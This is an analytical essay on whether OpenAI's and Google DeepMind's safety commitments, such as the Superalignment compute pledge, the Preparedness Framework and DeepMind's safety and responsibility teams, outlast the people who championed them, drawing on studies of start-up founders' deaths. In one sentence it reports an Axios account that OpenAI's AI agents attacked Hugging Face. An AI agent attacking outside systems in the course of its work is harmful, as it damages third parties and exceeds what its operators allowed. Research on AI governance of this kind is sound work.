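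A company will probably carry on as before after a champion of safety leaves, so some of its safety commitments should survive. A published policy or charter, for example, stays in place unless someone decides to withdraw or rewrite it and gets colleagues to agree. But many commitments can lapse without any such decision. A team that has to ask for its chips every quarter, for instance, can lose them because nobody senior argues for it. Keeping commitments like these takes the same authority that the Kims think founders provide, and a company that gets stuck in its habits will let them decay.

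A firm might also stop changing because the death has weakened it. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* describes a study of 25,000 start-ups that had lost a founder or early employee, each matched to a similar firm that hadn't. Losing a founding team member was associated with a 15% fall in employment and a 31% fall in revenue. Most of the damage came within a year, but some lasted at least a decade. A company that has lost nearly a third of its revenue may not be able to afford a move or a new line of business, whoever is in charge.

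*Early Joiners* (2023), co-written by J. Daniel Kim, extends the design to non-founders who joined a start-up in its first year. Losing one of them also did large harm to employment and revenue for ten years or more, while losing someone who joined later did only slight, temporary harm. This suggests that the importance of safety champions who aren't founders depends a good deal on when they arrived. Many heads of safety teams arrived years after their company began.

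*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper that also uses premature deaths, found that losing a founder raised staff turnover. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked alongside the founder for longer. When a leader who championed safety commitments leaves, much of the team that was supposed to carry on the work could therefore leave too, even if there was no quarrel.

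### How well these findings transfer to AI developers

The most obvious difference is that the firms in these studies were typically small, whereas the leading AI developers employ thousands of people, and Google DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. J. Daniel Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that the start-up result stands "in sharp contrast" to what researchers know about established organisations, where a change at the top often brings corporate renewal. It isn't clear which group OpenAI and Anthropic belong to. They are young and their founders still have unusual authority, but they also have layers of managers who can push through a change without a founder's help. I would guess Google DeepMind behaves more like an established firm, so the finding that departures slow change probably applies least well to it.

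A bigger problem is that these studies measure whether a firm survived, went public, grew, moved or switched industry, and an AI company could do well on all of these measures while its safety commitments lapsed. Critics of the companies worry about exactly this. The blueprint comparison is more relevant because it records whether a founder's idea was still in use, but that idea concerned how to manage employees, which the firm had commercial reasons to care about. The best match for a pledge of computing power would be evidence on whether companies' charitable or environmental spending survives a change of chief executive, since that spending also competes with uses that bring in money. A useful study would have to exclude successions that the board arranged to cut costs.

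The feature that makes the death studies convincing also limits how well they apply here. When a founder dies, the people left behind usually haven't just won an argument against that founder. They may well want to continue the founder's work, and nobody has chosen the successor for disagreeing with it. When the champion of a safety commitment resigns over a dispute about safety, as some did at OpenAI, the remaining leaders may have both the wish and the authority to drop the commitment.

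For this reason, the founder-death results probably understate the risk to a commitment after a dispute. However, a champion who resigns can talk to journalists, testify to legislators or hire former colleagues at a rival, and a company may keep a promise to avoid giving such a person more to say. The deaths in these studies are more like a champion retiring or moving to an unrelated job. In that case, it is reasonable to expect written rules to stay in place for a while and early trouble to appear in work that had relied on the champion to ask for resources.

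## OpenAI: a compute pledge that lapsed and a risk framework that lasted

In July 2023, OpenAI promised computing power for research on controlling very advanced AI, and in December it published a policy for judging how dangerous its models were. The people who first led each effort had left those jobs by the end of July 2024. OpenAI dissolved the research team and, by most accounts, never delivered the computing power. The policy is still in use, although OpenAI has revised it and repeatedly changed who runs it.

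### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023. Leike was already head of alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions. Alignment methods at the time relied on human supervision, which OpenAI expected to stop working once AI systems were much smarter than their supervisors. The new team aimed to solve this problem within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test it thoroughly, and then run it on a vast amount of computing power. The plan therefore depended on chips more than most research does. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that a fifth of the company's computing power "is not a small amount".

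OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. That wording specifies the cutoff date for counting the compute and the length of the pledge, but not how much compute OpenAI had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year.

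These readings differ a lot. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and has 400 by the fourth year.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in each of the four years | Total | Share of all computing in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5% |
| 5% each year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.25% |
| Most of it at the end | 1, 1, 2, 16 | 20 | 4% |

Under the most generous reading, safety gets four times as much computing power as under the other two. Even then, its share falls from a fifth to a twentieth by the fourth year. If most of the computing power was due at the end, OpenAI would have owed the team less than one unit in the ten months it existed.

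"Secured" is also ambiguous, because a company can secure chips by signing a contract for delivery years later. If OpenAI had 100 units running and another 200 on order, 20% could mean 20 units or 60.

OpenAI also did not promise the computing power to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could reasonably count chips that other groups used for the same problem toward the pledge. Counting ordinary product testing would be harder to justify, because the announcement described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

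### From the pledge to the end of the team

The main events took less than a year.

- **July 2023:** OpenAI announces the pledge and the team.
- **November 2023:** Sutskever and other board members fire Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebel, Altman returns, and Sutskever leaves the board and stops directing the team.
- **December 2023:** The team publishes experiments in which a weaker AI model controls a stronger one.
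- **Up to May 2024:** Senior managers repeatedly refuse the team's requests for more chips.
- **Mid-May 2024:** Sutskever leaves OpenAI, Leike resigns within days, and the company disbands the team and reassigns the remaining staff, who number about 25.

Most public information about the team's computing power comes from Kahn's report, published four days after Leike explained his resignation. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between reviews, but managers routinely refused. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those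 involved in the decisions.

Leike's public statement supports the outline of this account. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

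OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and Quartz got no immediate reply either. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike on social media, thanking him and saying that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Kahn reports no comment from them on the missing chips, and their reply seems more like a statement of different priorities than a denial.

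Six sources who agree make a fairly strong case, though they may have worked together and compared notes, and some may have been bitter about how things ended. They also had something to lose by talking, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause and OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, the threat makes it unwise to read much into the lack of earlier public complaints.

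A bigger gap is that none of these reports gives the amount of computing power the team received. The sources' account shows a clear breach if OpenAI owed 20% from the first year. If it owed 5%, the team might have received far less than that or close to it.

It seems fair to say that the pledge has lapsed, even though its four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could still reach the promised rate through growth alone. If it now has 1,000 units on the scale used above, spending 2% of them on the right kind of alignment research would come to 20 units a year, as much as the most generous reading requires. But that could happen without anyone deciding to honour the pledge, in which case the pledge wouldn't be directing OpenAI's resources. And since May 2024 the pledge has been without the team that OpenAI had called its main bet.

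### Did the trouble begin before the departures?

The team apparently wasn't getting the computing power it was promised even while Sutskever still had influence, so losing him does not seem to have caused the lapse. Kahn's sources said the team never came close to getting 20%, which would include the four months before the board crisis.

They disagreed about what happened next. Five said that chips became harder to get after November 2023. One said that the shortage had troubled the team from the start and that the others were wrong to connect it with the crisis. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a team can start with too few chips and then find it even harder to get more. Leike's statement that the work was getting "harder and harder" fits a decline, but doesn't show when it began.

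Four months is also a short time, perhaps two of OpenAI's quarterly budgets. The company might have meant to make up an early shortfall later, in which case the crisis could have turned a delay into a failure to deliver. The sources offered a plausible reason: Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Leike stayed for another six months and could point to a published promise, but that wasn't enough to secure the compute.

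However, Sutskever had tried and failed to remove the chief executive before he stepped back, and that failed attempt would probably have hurt his team's standing even if he had returned to work.

Sworn evidence from 2026 suggests that the relationship between Sutskever and Altman was in trouble before the pledge existed. Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder and co-founder of OpenAI, who claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever described collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. He confirmed that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 vote. The pledge's most powerful champion was therefore considering removing the chief executive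 whose support it would need by November 2022, about eight months before OpenAI announced it. This doesn't show that Altman ever intended to withhold the chips, but it suggests that the arrangement was already unsound before the board crisis.

According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever also testified that the Superalignment team was doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". He still owned about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, so he had little financial reason to damage the company. But press accounts of the testimony by Sutskever, Murati and a former safety employee, Rosie Campbell, don't include the number of chips the team received, though the full transcripts may.

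KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned the company's founding purpose and not the 2023 pledge, so the verdict doesn't settle the matter either. Kahn's anonymous sources remain the best evidence about the chips. They suggest that OpenAI was underdelivering before Sutskever lost authority, and that losing him probably made the shortfall worse. The departures had a clearer effect on the team, which OpenAI disbanded within days of its leaders' resignations.

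### Where the later teams and their work went

OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment staff into its wider research effort. Less than ten days later, as Fortune (2024) reported, it announced a Safety and Security Committee to review its safeguards and make recommendations to the board. The committee added oversight but didn't replace the Superalignment research team.

Many of the researchers soon left anyway. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight who had recently resigned from work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. One was John Schulman, a co-founder who had been leading alignment work and moved to Anthropic. The start-up studies found that losing a founder raises staff turnover even without a quarrel, and the quarrel at OpenAI had been very public.

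The company was also growing quickly. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, puts OpenAI's staff at 770 in November 2023 and 1,700 in October 2024. Even if all 25 people remaining on the Superalignment team had continued the same research in a new team, their share of the staff would have roughly halved.

OpenAI next disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI. He told staff, in a message the newsletter reproduced, that an economics group, until recently part of his team, would move under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that everyone else would join other teams. He said he was helping to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

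The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports sworn testimony from Campbell, a member of the team, that OpenAI offered staff the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted to do. She left, and told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that kind of work. The account also puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about half a year too late, so its dates aren't reliable. Still, it suggests that the economics research moved while at least some of the readiness work stopped.

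Brundage's departure was much friendlier than Leike's. He wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his independent research. So a team can disappear along with its leader even without an open dispute. It isn't clear that his resignation caused the team's breakup, though. He announced the two together, and a plan to break up the team could equally have encouraged him to leave.

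Achiam's team lasted less than a year and a half. Altman had announced it on 25 September 2024, the day that Murati said she was leaving. Despite its name, it existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a different job from alignment research. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* confirmed that the company had transferred its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". (Platformer's author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.)

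Achiam hadn't resigned, so his team didn't end because he left the company, although his new title may have given him less authority. The projects Brundage had passed to him then needed someone else to run them, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone took them over. Anyone who checked in November 2024 would have recorded the projects as transferred, so finding out whether such work persists requires following it past the first transfer.

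### A risk policy that changed hands

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which describes how the company will track, evaluate and guard against catastrophic risks from its models. The first version covered cyberattacks, persuasion, AI systems acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI called the framework a "living document", so the company intended from the start to revise it.

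Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, was the first head of the Preparedness team. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning and did not publicly announce the change. The newsletter Obsolete quotes a former senior employee who found this alarming because Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. Candela gave up the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare.

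OpenAI then put a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance and spread the rest of the preparedness work across several teams. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the committee. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". This makes a change of leader routine, so the policy depends less on any one person. But a leader with a one-year term has little time to build the authority to oppose a launch that the chief executive wants.

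These changes were also more orderly than the end of Superalignment. Mądry and Candela both took other jobs at OpenAI, and neither publicly criticised the company when he left the post. Candela helped prepare the second version of the framework before he moved. OpenAI published it in April 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked the company to comment on his exit.

The revision strengthened the policy in one respect, by explaining in more detail who makes decisions and how. Carl Zeiss's firm kept its founders' methods partly by creating roles that later recruits could fill, and a written procedure may similarly help OpenAI keep its own. But the document doesn't name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't easily tell whom to hold responsible.

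OpenAI also removed a demanding promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Such tests help show what a determined person could get a model to do, which testing the ordinary version may not reveal. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was broadly pleased with the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Dropping the promise weakened the framework, though its basic process stayed in place.

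The effect of a policy like this also depends on which launches it covers and how much time testers have, and OpenAI could change both without changing the framework's text. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI disputed that description and said its practices were still rigorous. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report that described the tool as a frontier model.

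The strongest evidence that the framework still matters is that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and reported delays to the model's development and launch. Mądry had left his post more than two years earlier, and following the policy now had a commercial cost, so the framework is less likely to have survived through inertia alone.

OpenAI's delay of a model with dangerous hacking abilities isn't conclusive evidence that its framework influenced the decision, because OpenAI itself is the source for the delay and had other reasons to be careful. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also made an agreement with state attorneys general in 2025. It might have delayed the model even without a framework.

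The planned rewrite could strengthen or weaken the policy, depending on which of the old obligations it keeps, especially any that require OpenAI to stop. A serious incident gives staff who want stricter rules a new argument, but a complete rewrite also makes it easy to drop a demanding promise while attention is on the new ones.

### Why the framework may have lasted

The Zeiss case suggested that safety work would last longer where launches depend on it, and OpenAI's record fits that. Staff outside the safety teams need a model's rating before they can plan its release, so they have a reason to keep the rating process running whoever leads it. No launch depended on results from Superalignment, or probably on most of the work at AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and OpenAI disbanded all three teams. OpenAI also dropped the framework's promise of extra tests on specially trained models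 in 2025, which fits this explanation because a launch can go ahead without them.

But the framework differs from the computing pledge in other ways that could also explain its survival. It almost certainly requires far fewer resources than a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power. Outsiders would also notice if OpenAI dropped it, partly because the company promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to test its most advanced models before release and publish the results.

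The framework may also have lasted because OpenAI's top leaders prefer this kind of safety work. Altman and Brockman expressed that preference in their reply to Leike, and they were still running the company when it rated Astra. If their support kept the framework in place, its most important champions never left, and the case would provide little evidence about whether a policy can survive without its champions.

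A commitment that was cheap but unrelated to launches would help separate these explanations. Mission Alignment comes closest. Its seven employees can't have cost OpenAI very much, but the company still disbanded the team. This is only slight evidence for the launch explanation, because a company might disband a small team with a vague remit for many reasons.

A policy that is useful for launches also comes under pressure, because the people most eager to release a model have a reason to shorten or avoid its review. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes sworn testimony from Murati about an internal board that reviewed new models before release. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass this board, and that she did not believe him. If she is right, having a review before launch did not guarantee that every model would go through it.

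### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish the share of its computing power or staff that goes to safety. It publishes safety reports for many of its models, so outsiders can learn how it rated a model's risks, but not how much it devotes to research into controlling later ones. The 2023 pledge was ambiguous, but it included a number that outsiders could cite when criticizing the company.

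It is also hard to follow who leads the work. OpenAI merged it with research under a new vice-president in July 2026. The Safety and Security Committee is meant to provide some continuity at board level. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, became its chair in September 2024, by which time Altman had left the committee. But of the five OpenAI staff who served with Altman and other directors on the original committee, only two still had the same or similar jobs at the company by April 2025.

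Even people inside OpenAI have struggled to track its commitments. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former employee told Obsolete, adding that it was also unclear whether the company had kept its promises and who was working on them. A new head of safety who faced the same confusion could let a commitment lapse without knowing it existed.

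## Google DeepMind: a safety team through a merger and a change of chief executive

DeepMind has had staff working on AGI safety since 2016, two years after Google bought the company. The team grew through the 2023 merger with Google Brain and appears intact after Demis Hassabis stepped back as chief executive in August 2026. Other safety arrangements at DeepMind have fared worse, including one that failed while all the founders were still in their jobs.

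| Arrangement | Position of its champions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board agreed in 2014 | All founders in post | Lapsed |
| Technical safety team during the 2023 merger | Hassabis and Shane Legg in post | Kept |
| Technical safety team since August 2026 | Hassabis now chair, Legg apparently in post | Apparently kept, after two months |
| AI responsibility team since September 2026 | Hassabis now chair | Moved, at unknown strength |

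### Who runs and protects the technical team

Of DeepMind's three founders, Legg has stayed closest to safety work. The safety team, now called AGI Safety and Alignment, grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. By early 2025 it had two main groups. One studied how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and how to understand a model by examining its internal workings. The other developed and applied the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team. Legg was its executive sponsor, meaning he backed the team but didn't manage it day to day.

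This arrangement spreads the champion's job over several people, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently relied on Sutskever alone to win arguments over chips. If Legg or one of the managers left DeepMind, the others could still do that job. But the team's research may depend on fewer people than the list of leaders suggests. In early 2025, Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. If he left, the team might keep its name, staff and budget but do rather different work.

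The reporting lines are harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described two internal review bodies in March 2026. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects. Stanford University's profile *Tom Lue*, from around May 2026, says that Lue, a lawyer and DeepMind's vice-president for frontier AI global affairs, oversaw "frontier AI safety & governance teams" as well as legal and public policy staff. So even before Hassabis stepped back, some safety staff answered to an executive who worked mainly on law and policy. It isn't clear how his authority fitted with that of the technical team's four leaders.

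In 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, or about 90% in under two years. It had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. That range excluded staff who worked on the safety of current products or on making models resist attack. At those growth rates, the team would have had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

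The merger came a few months into that period. If it doubled the laboratory's staff, a safety team that nearly doubled would have had about the same share of the staff as before. Google doesn't appear to have published a later count of the team, or a figure for the whole laboratory counted the same way, so outsiders can't work out the share then or now. But DeepMind never promised a particular share. It maintained a team with a fairly stable remit and let it grow, so "kept" seems the right description of its commitment in the years to 2025.

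The Frontier Safety Framework may also have given the team some protection. Its first version came out shortly before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Approval from Hassabis and Legg wasn't enough, so the safety team had to win agreement from people across Google. That must have been slow, and the team probably had to give up some of what it wanted. But managers outside DeepMind have now endorsed the policy, and they will still have their reasons for keeping it when a founder steps back.

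### Why the 2023 merger is a weak test

In April 2023, Google announced that it was combining DeepMind with Brain and that Hassabis would run the merged laboratory. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions. He put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee research, and Legg was one of the five people who would choose its members. Hassabis promised to build AI "safely and responsibly", but he announced no equivalent board for safety and didn't mention the safety team.

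The merger changed the organisation around the safety team, but Hassabis and Legg, the team's senior champions, both stayed. The merger is therefore evidence that the team could survive a reorganisation, but not of how it would do without them.

The merger is more useful as a comparison. Google was under intense commercial pressure when it happened. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, recalls that Google had declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the merger was part of its attempt to catch up. The safety team still grew quickly. Google is trying to catch up again, this time with Hassabis out of daily management. If the team shrinks over the next year or two, commercial pressure alone will be a less convincing explanation, because the team grew under similar pressure in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because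 the technology, the competitors and the cost of chips have all changed.

Google also moved more safety work into the merged laboratory. In April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from the company's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Two years later, Google moved a responsibility team out of DeepMind, which fits poorly with that reason.

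### The governance the founders wanted

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had also sought protections that wouldn't depend on them keeping their jobs. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never published a list of the board's members. According to several later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, with Elon Musk attending, and never became a working body.

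The founders then spent years trying to get DeepMind a separate legal status within Google's parent company. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a structure like those non-profits use, arguing that a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders informed staff in spring 2021.

Google had agreed to the ethics board and didn't maintain it, so that commitment lapsed. The founders also asked for legal independence, but Google never promised it, so it broke no commitment when the talks failed. The failure still left DeepMind without the protection its founders thought it needed.

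The commitment to an ethics board lapsed while the founders who championed it were still in their jobs. They may have had the most influence over Google just before they agreed to sell. Johnson's study of the Paris Opera suggested that a founder's choices partly reflect whose support the founder needs, and the same may hold for a buyer's promises. Google needed the founders to sign in 2014, but a year later it owned the company, and they could have enforced the agreement only by resigning or embarrassing their employer.

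DeepMind instead has the two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks projects against Google's AI Principles. Google DeepMind describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, and that description doesn't mention a power to stop a launch. Google can also rewrite the principles, as it did in February 2025 when it withdrew a pledge about weapons. Both councils may do careful work, but their members are employees, and some of the projects they review belong to their superiors. If DeepMind had won its independence, Google would presumably have needed DeepMind's agreement to take a safety team away from it.

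### When Hassabis lost authority

Hassabis's move to chair, announced on 5 August 2026, is the first direct test of how DeepMind's safety work fares after a founder gives up control. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory as senior vice-president and report to Pichai. Nobody took over Hassabis's old title. Hassabis will advise Kavukcuoglu and other leaders, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

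However, Hassabis had been handing over authority for about three years by then. Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, cites two people who said that he passed the management of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. In June 2025, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before the August announcement. An engineer told Nolan that the company had also been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argues that the change of title didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running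 DeepMind day to day.

The right date therefore depends on the type of decision. By mid-2025, Hassabis had probably given up most of his control over the testing and release of Gemini models. For decisions about the whole laboratory, such as which teams belong to it, August 2026 is the better date.

For the technical safety team, a more basic difficulty is that Legg is its closest champion, and neither August message to staff mentions him or any safety team. If he is still the team's sponsor, this case tests only the protection that Hassabis provided from above. That protection may have mattered a good deal. Cai refers to earlier Reuters reporting that Hassabis had worked against some plans that could have brought in new revenue, though his allies inside Google denied that he had neglected the business. A safety team benefits from a leader who is willing to turn down money, even one who takes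 little interest in its daily work.

Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years, and Hassabis praised him for championing its mission from the start. Among the firms in the Stanford project, founders' blueprints changed about half as often when no outsider became chief executive, so the choice of an insider is mildly encouraging. In a message to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". He then described his primary focus as delivering Google's plans for Gemini and called for "absolute intention and velocity". A new leader would promise continuity whatever he intended, so the priority he gave Gemini is more informative. However, one would also expect that priority from someone whose company has just missed several release dates.

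The technical team may be most vulnerable to a shortage of computing power. In early 2025 its leaders said that none of their projects was short of it, that they didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future, and that they were short of people instead. They were recruiting, which gave them a reason to sound well supplied, but Superalignment's staff described a much worse position at OpenAI. Circumstances have since changed. Two of Cai's sources blamed the neglect of areas such as coding on a lack of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's leaders. Another said that senior people in Google's cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips. If the disputes ease because DeepMind gives way more often, its research teams will have fewer chips to share.

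Google co-founder Sergey Brin has also been using his influence to steer resources towards AI that can improve itself, according to one of the same sources. That work would use the same limited supply of chips and arguably make safety research more urgent.

Some of the people who protected long-term research have also left. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him, left at the time of the August changes. Staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their teams. Nobody has reported that the technical safety team was one of them. But, like the research unrelated to Gemini, much of the safety team's work isn't needed for Google to release its next model.

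### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

The clearest change since August concerns a separate group, DeepMind's AI responsibility team of about 90 people. Google decided to transfer it in early September to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in late August after seeing an internal email and staff message boards. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech, summarizes the Journal's report in detail.

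Staff had been told to expect a change like this. On 6 August, the day after the change of chief executive, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. If the responsibility team was one of them, the label "nontechnical" seems inaccurate, because the team tests whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon.

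The transfer is well documented, as is the fact that some team members asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind and managers turned them down. Google didn't deny the transfer. It told the Journal that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Staff fear that their research will be less independent, that they will see less of what Gemini's developers are doing, and that they will therefore fail to ask the right questions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a worry about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. These are predictions, and nobody has yet pointed to a test that the team failed to run or a danger that it missed because of the move. Staff know the work better than anyone outside, but they also have career reasons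 to prefer DeepMind, where the research is more prestigious and the skills they build are easier to take to another laboratory. The refused transfers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Refusing them kept the team together, but it also kept people in a division where they didn't want to be, and some of them may now leave.

Google's own reasoning in 2024 is perhaps the best argument on the staff's side. If Responsible AI teams did better work near the people building the models, such a team loses something when it is moved away, whatever it gains from being closer to other responsibility staff. It isn't clear how many of the people who joined DeepMind in 2024 were among the 90 who left it in 2026. Google also moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group around the time of the 2024 transfer, so it has never kept all of this work in one place.

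King reportedly gave staff assurances about computing power, headcount and access. Outsiders would need figures and terms to check whether Google honours these assurances. Their value also depends on whether King or her successor has the authority to make Gemini's developers cooperate. If King has moved with the team, one of the Responsibility and Safety Council's two chairs now works outside the laboratory whose projects the council reviews.

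The team has moved, but whether Google has also diluted its work depends on facts that aren't public: how early the testers see an unreleased model, whether they can still publish unwelcome results, and whether anyone in global affairs can delay a launch on their advice. OpenAI's record suggested that safety work lasts longer when launches depend on it. Google needs results on chemical and biological risks to apply its Frontier Safety Framework, so testing for those risks should survive. The research on chatbots' psychological effects looks more vulnerable, because no launch has to wait for it and it could produce findings that a company's lobbyists would not want to explain to legislators.

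Google has also not made clear which safety teams remain in DeepMind. The accounts of the move don't mention the AGI Safety and Alignment team, which has presumably stayed with the other research groups. It is less certain whether the governance staff under Lue stayed, because his job already combined safety with public policy.

### Whether the change of chief executive caused the move

Google must have begun planning to take the responsibility team while Hassabis was still chief executive. He helped to announce the transfer of teams one day after giving up his post, and a company of Google's size doesn't plan such a reorganisation overnight. The dates therefore give little support to the idea that Google took the team because he was no longer there to defend it. There is also no public evidence that he objected.

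It seems more likely that both changes came from the same wish to bring DeepMind under closer control. Cai describes them as further eroding the autonomy that the laboratory began to lose when Google bought it in 2014. By August, Google had missed three deadlines for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and an engineer told Nolan that Google usually responded to underperformance with a huge reorganisation. A Google spokesperson disputed part of this account, saying that power was not shifting to California and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026 with Sam Altman firmly in charge, which suggests that companies under competitive pressure rearrange their safety teams whether or not the chief executive changes.

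Relations between DeepMind's leaders and some of its safety staff had also worsened before August. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the AI safety team, resigned in June over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose on classified networks. He said he had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Dean as an ally. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), several other employees publicly gave the same reason for resigning. The dispute was about military use rather than the technical team's research, but it showed that staff could lose an argument against a contract Google wanted even with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as a possible ally.

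The departure may still have played a part. If Hassabis had been losing influence since 2023, Google may have found the transfer easier to arrange in 2026 than when he had full control. In that case his gradual loss of authority would have contributed, and the August announcement would only have made that loss official. Deciding between these explanations would require internal records of who proposed the transfer, when, and whether anyone senior argued against it.

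Legg's departure would be a more informative test for the technical team than Hassabis's, because Legg has been the team's sponsor and led the council that deals with the risks it studies. If Legg left for reasons unrelated to safety and the team still had its people, chips and access to Gemini a year later, that would be good evidence that the commitment no longer depended on a founder.

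## Commitments that changed while their authors stayed

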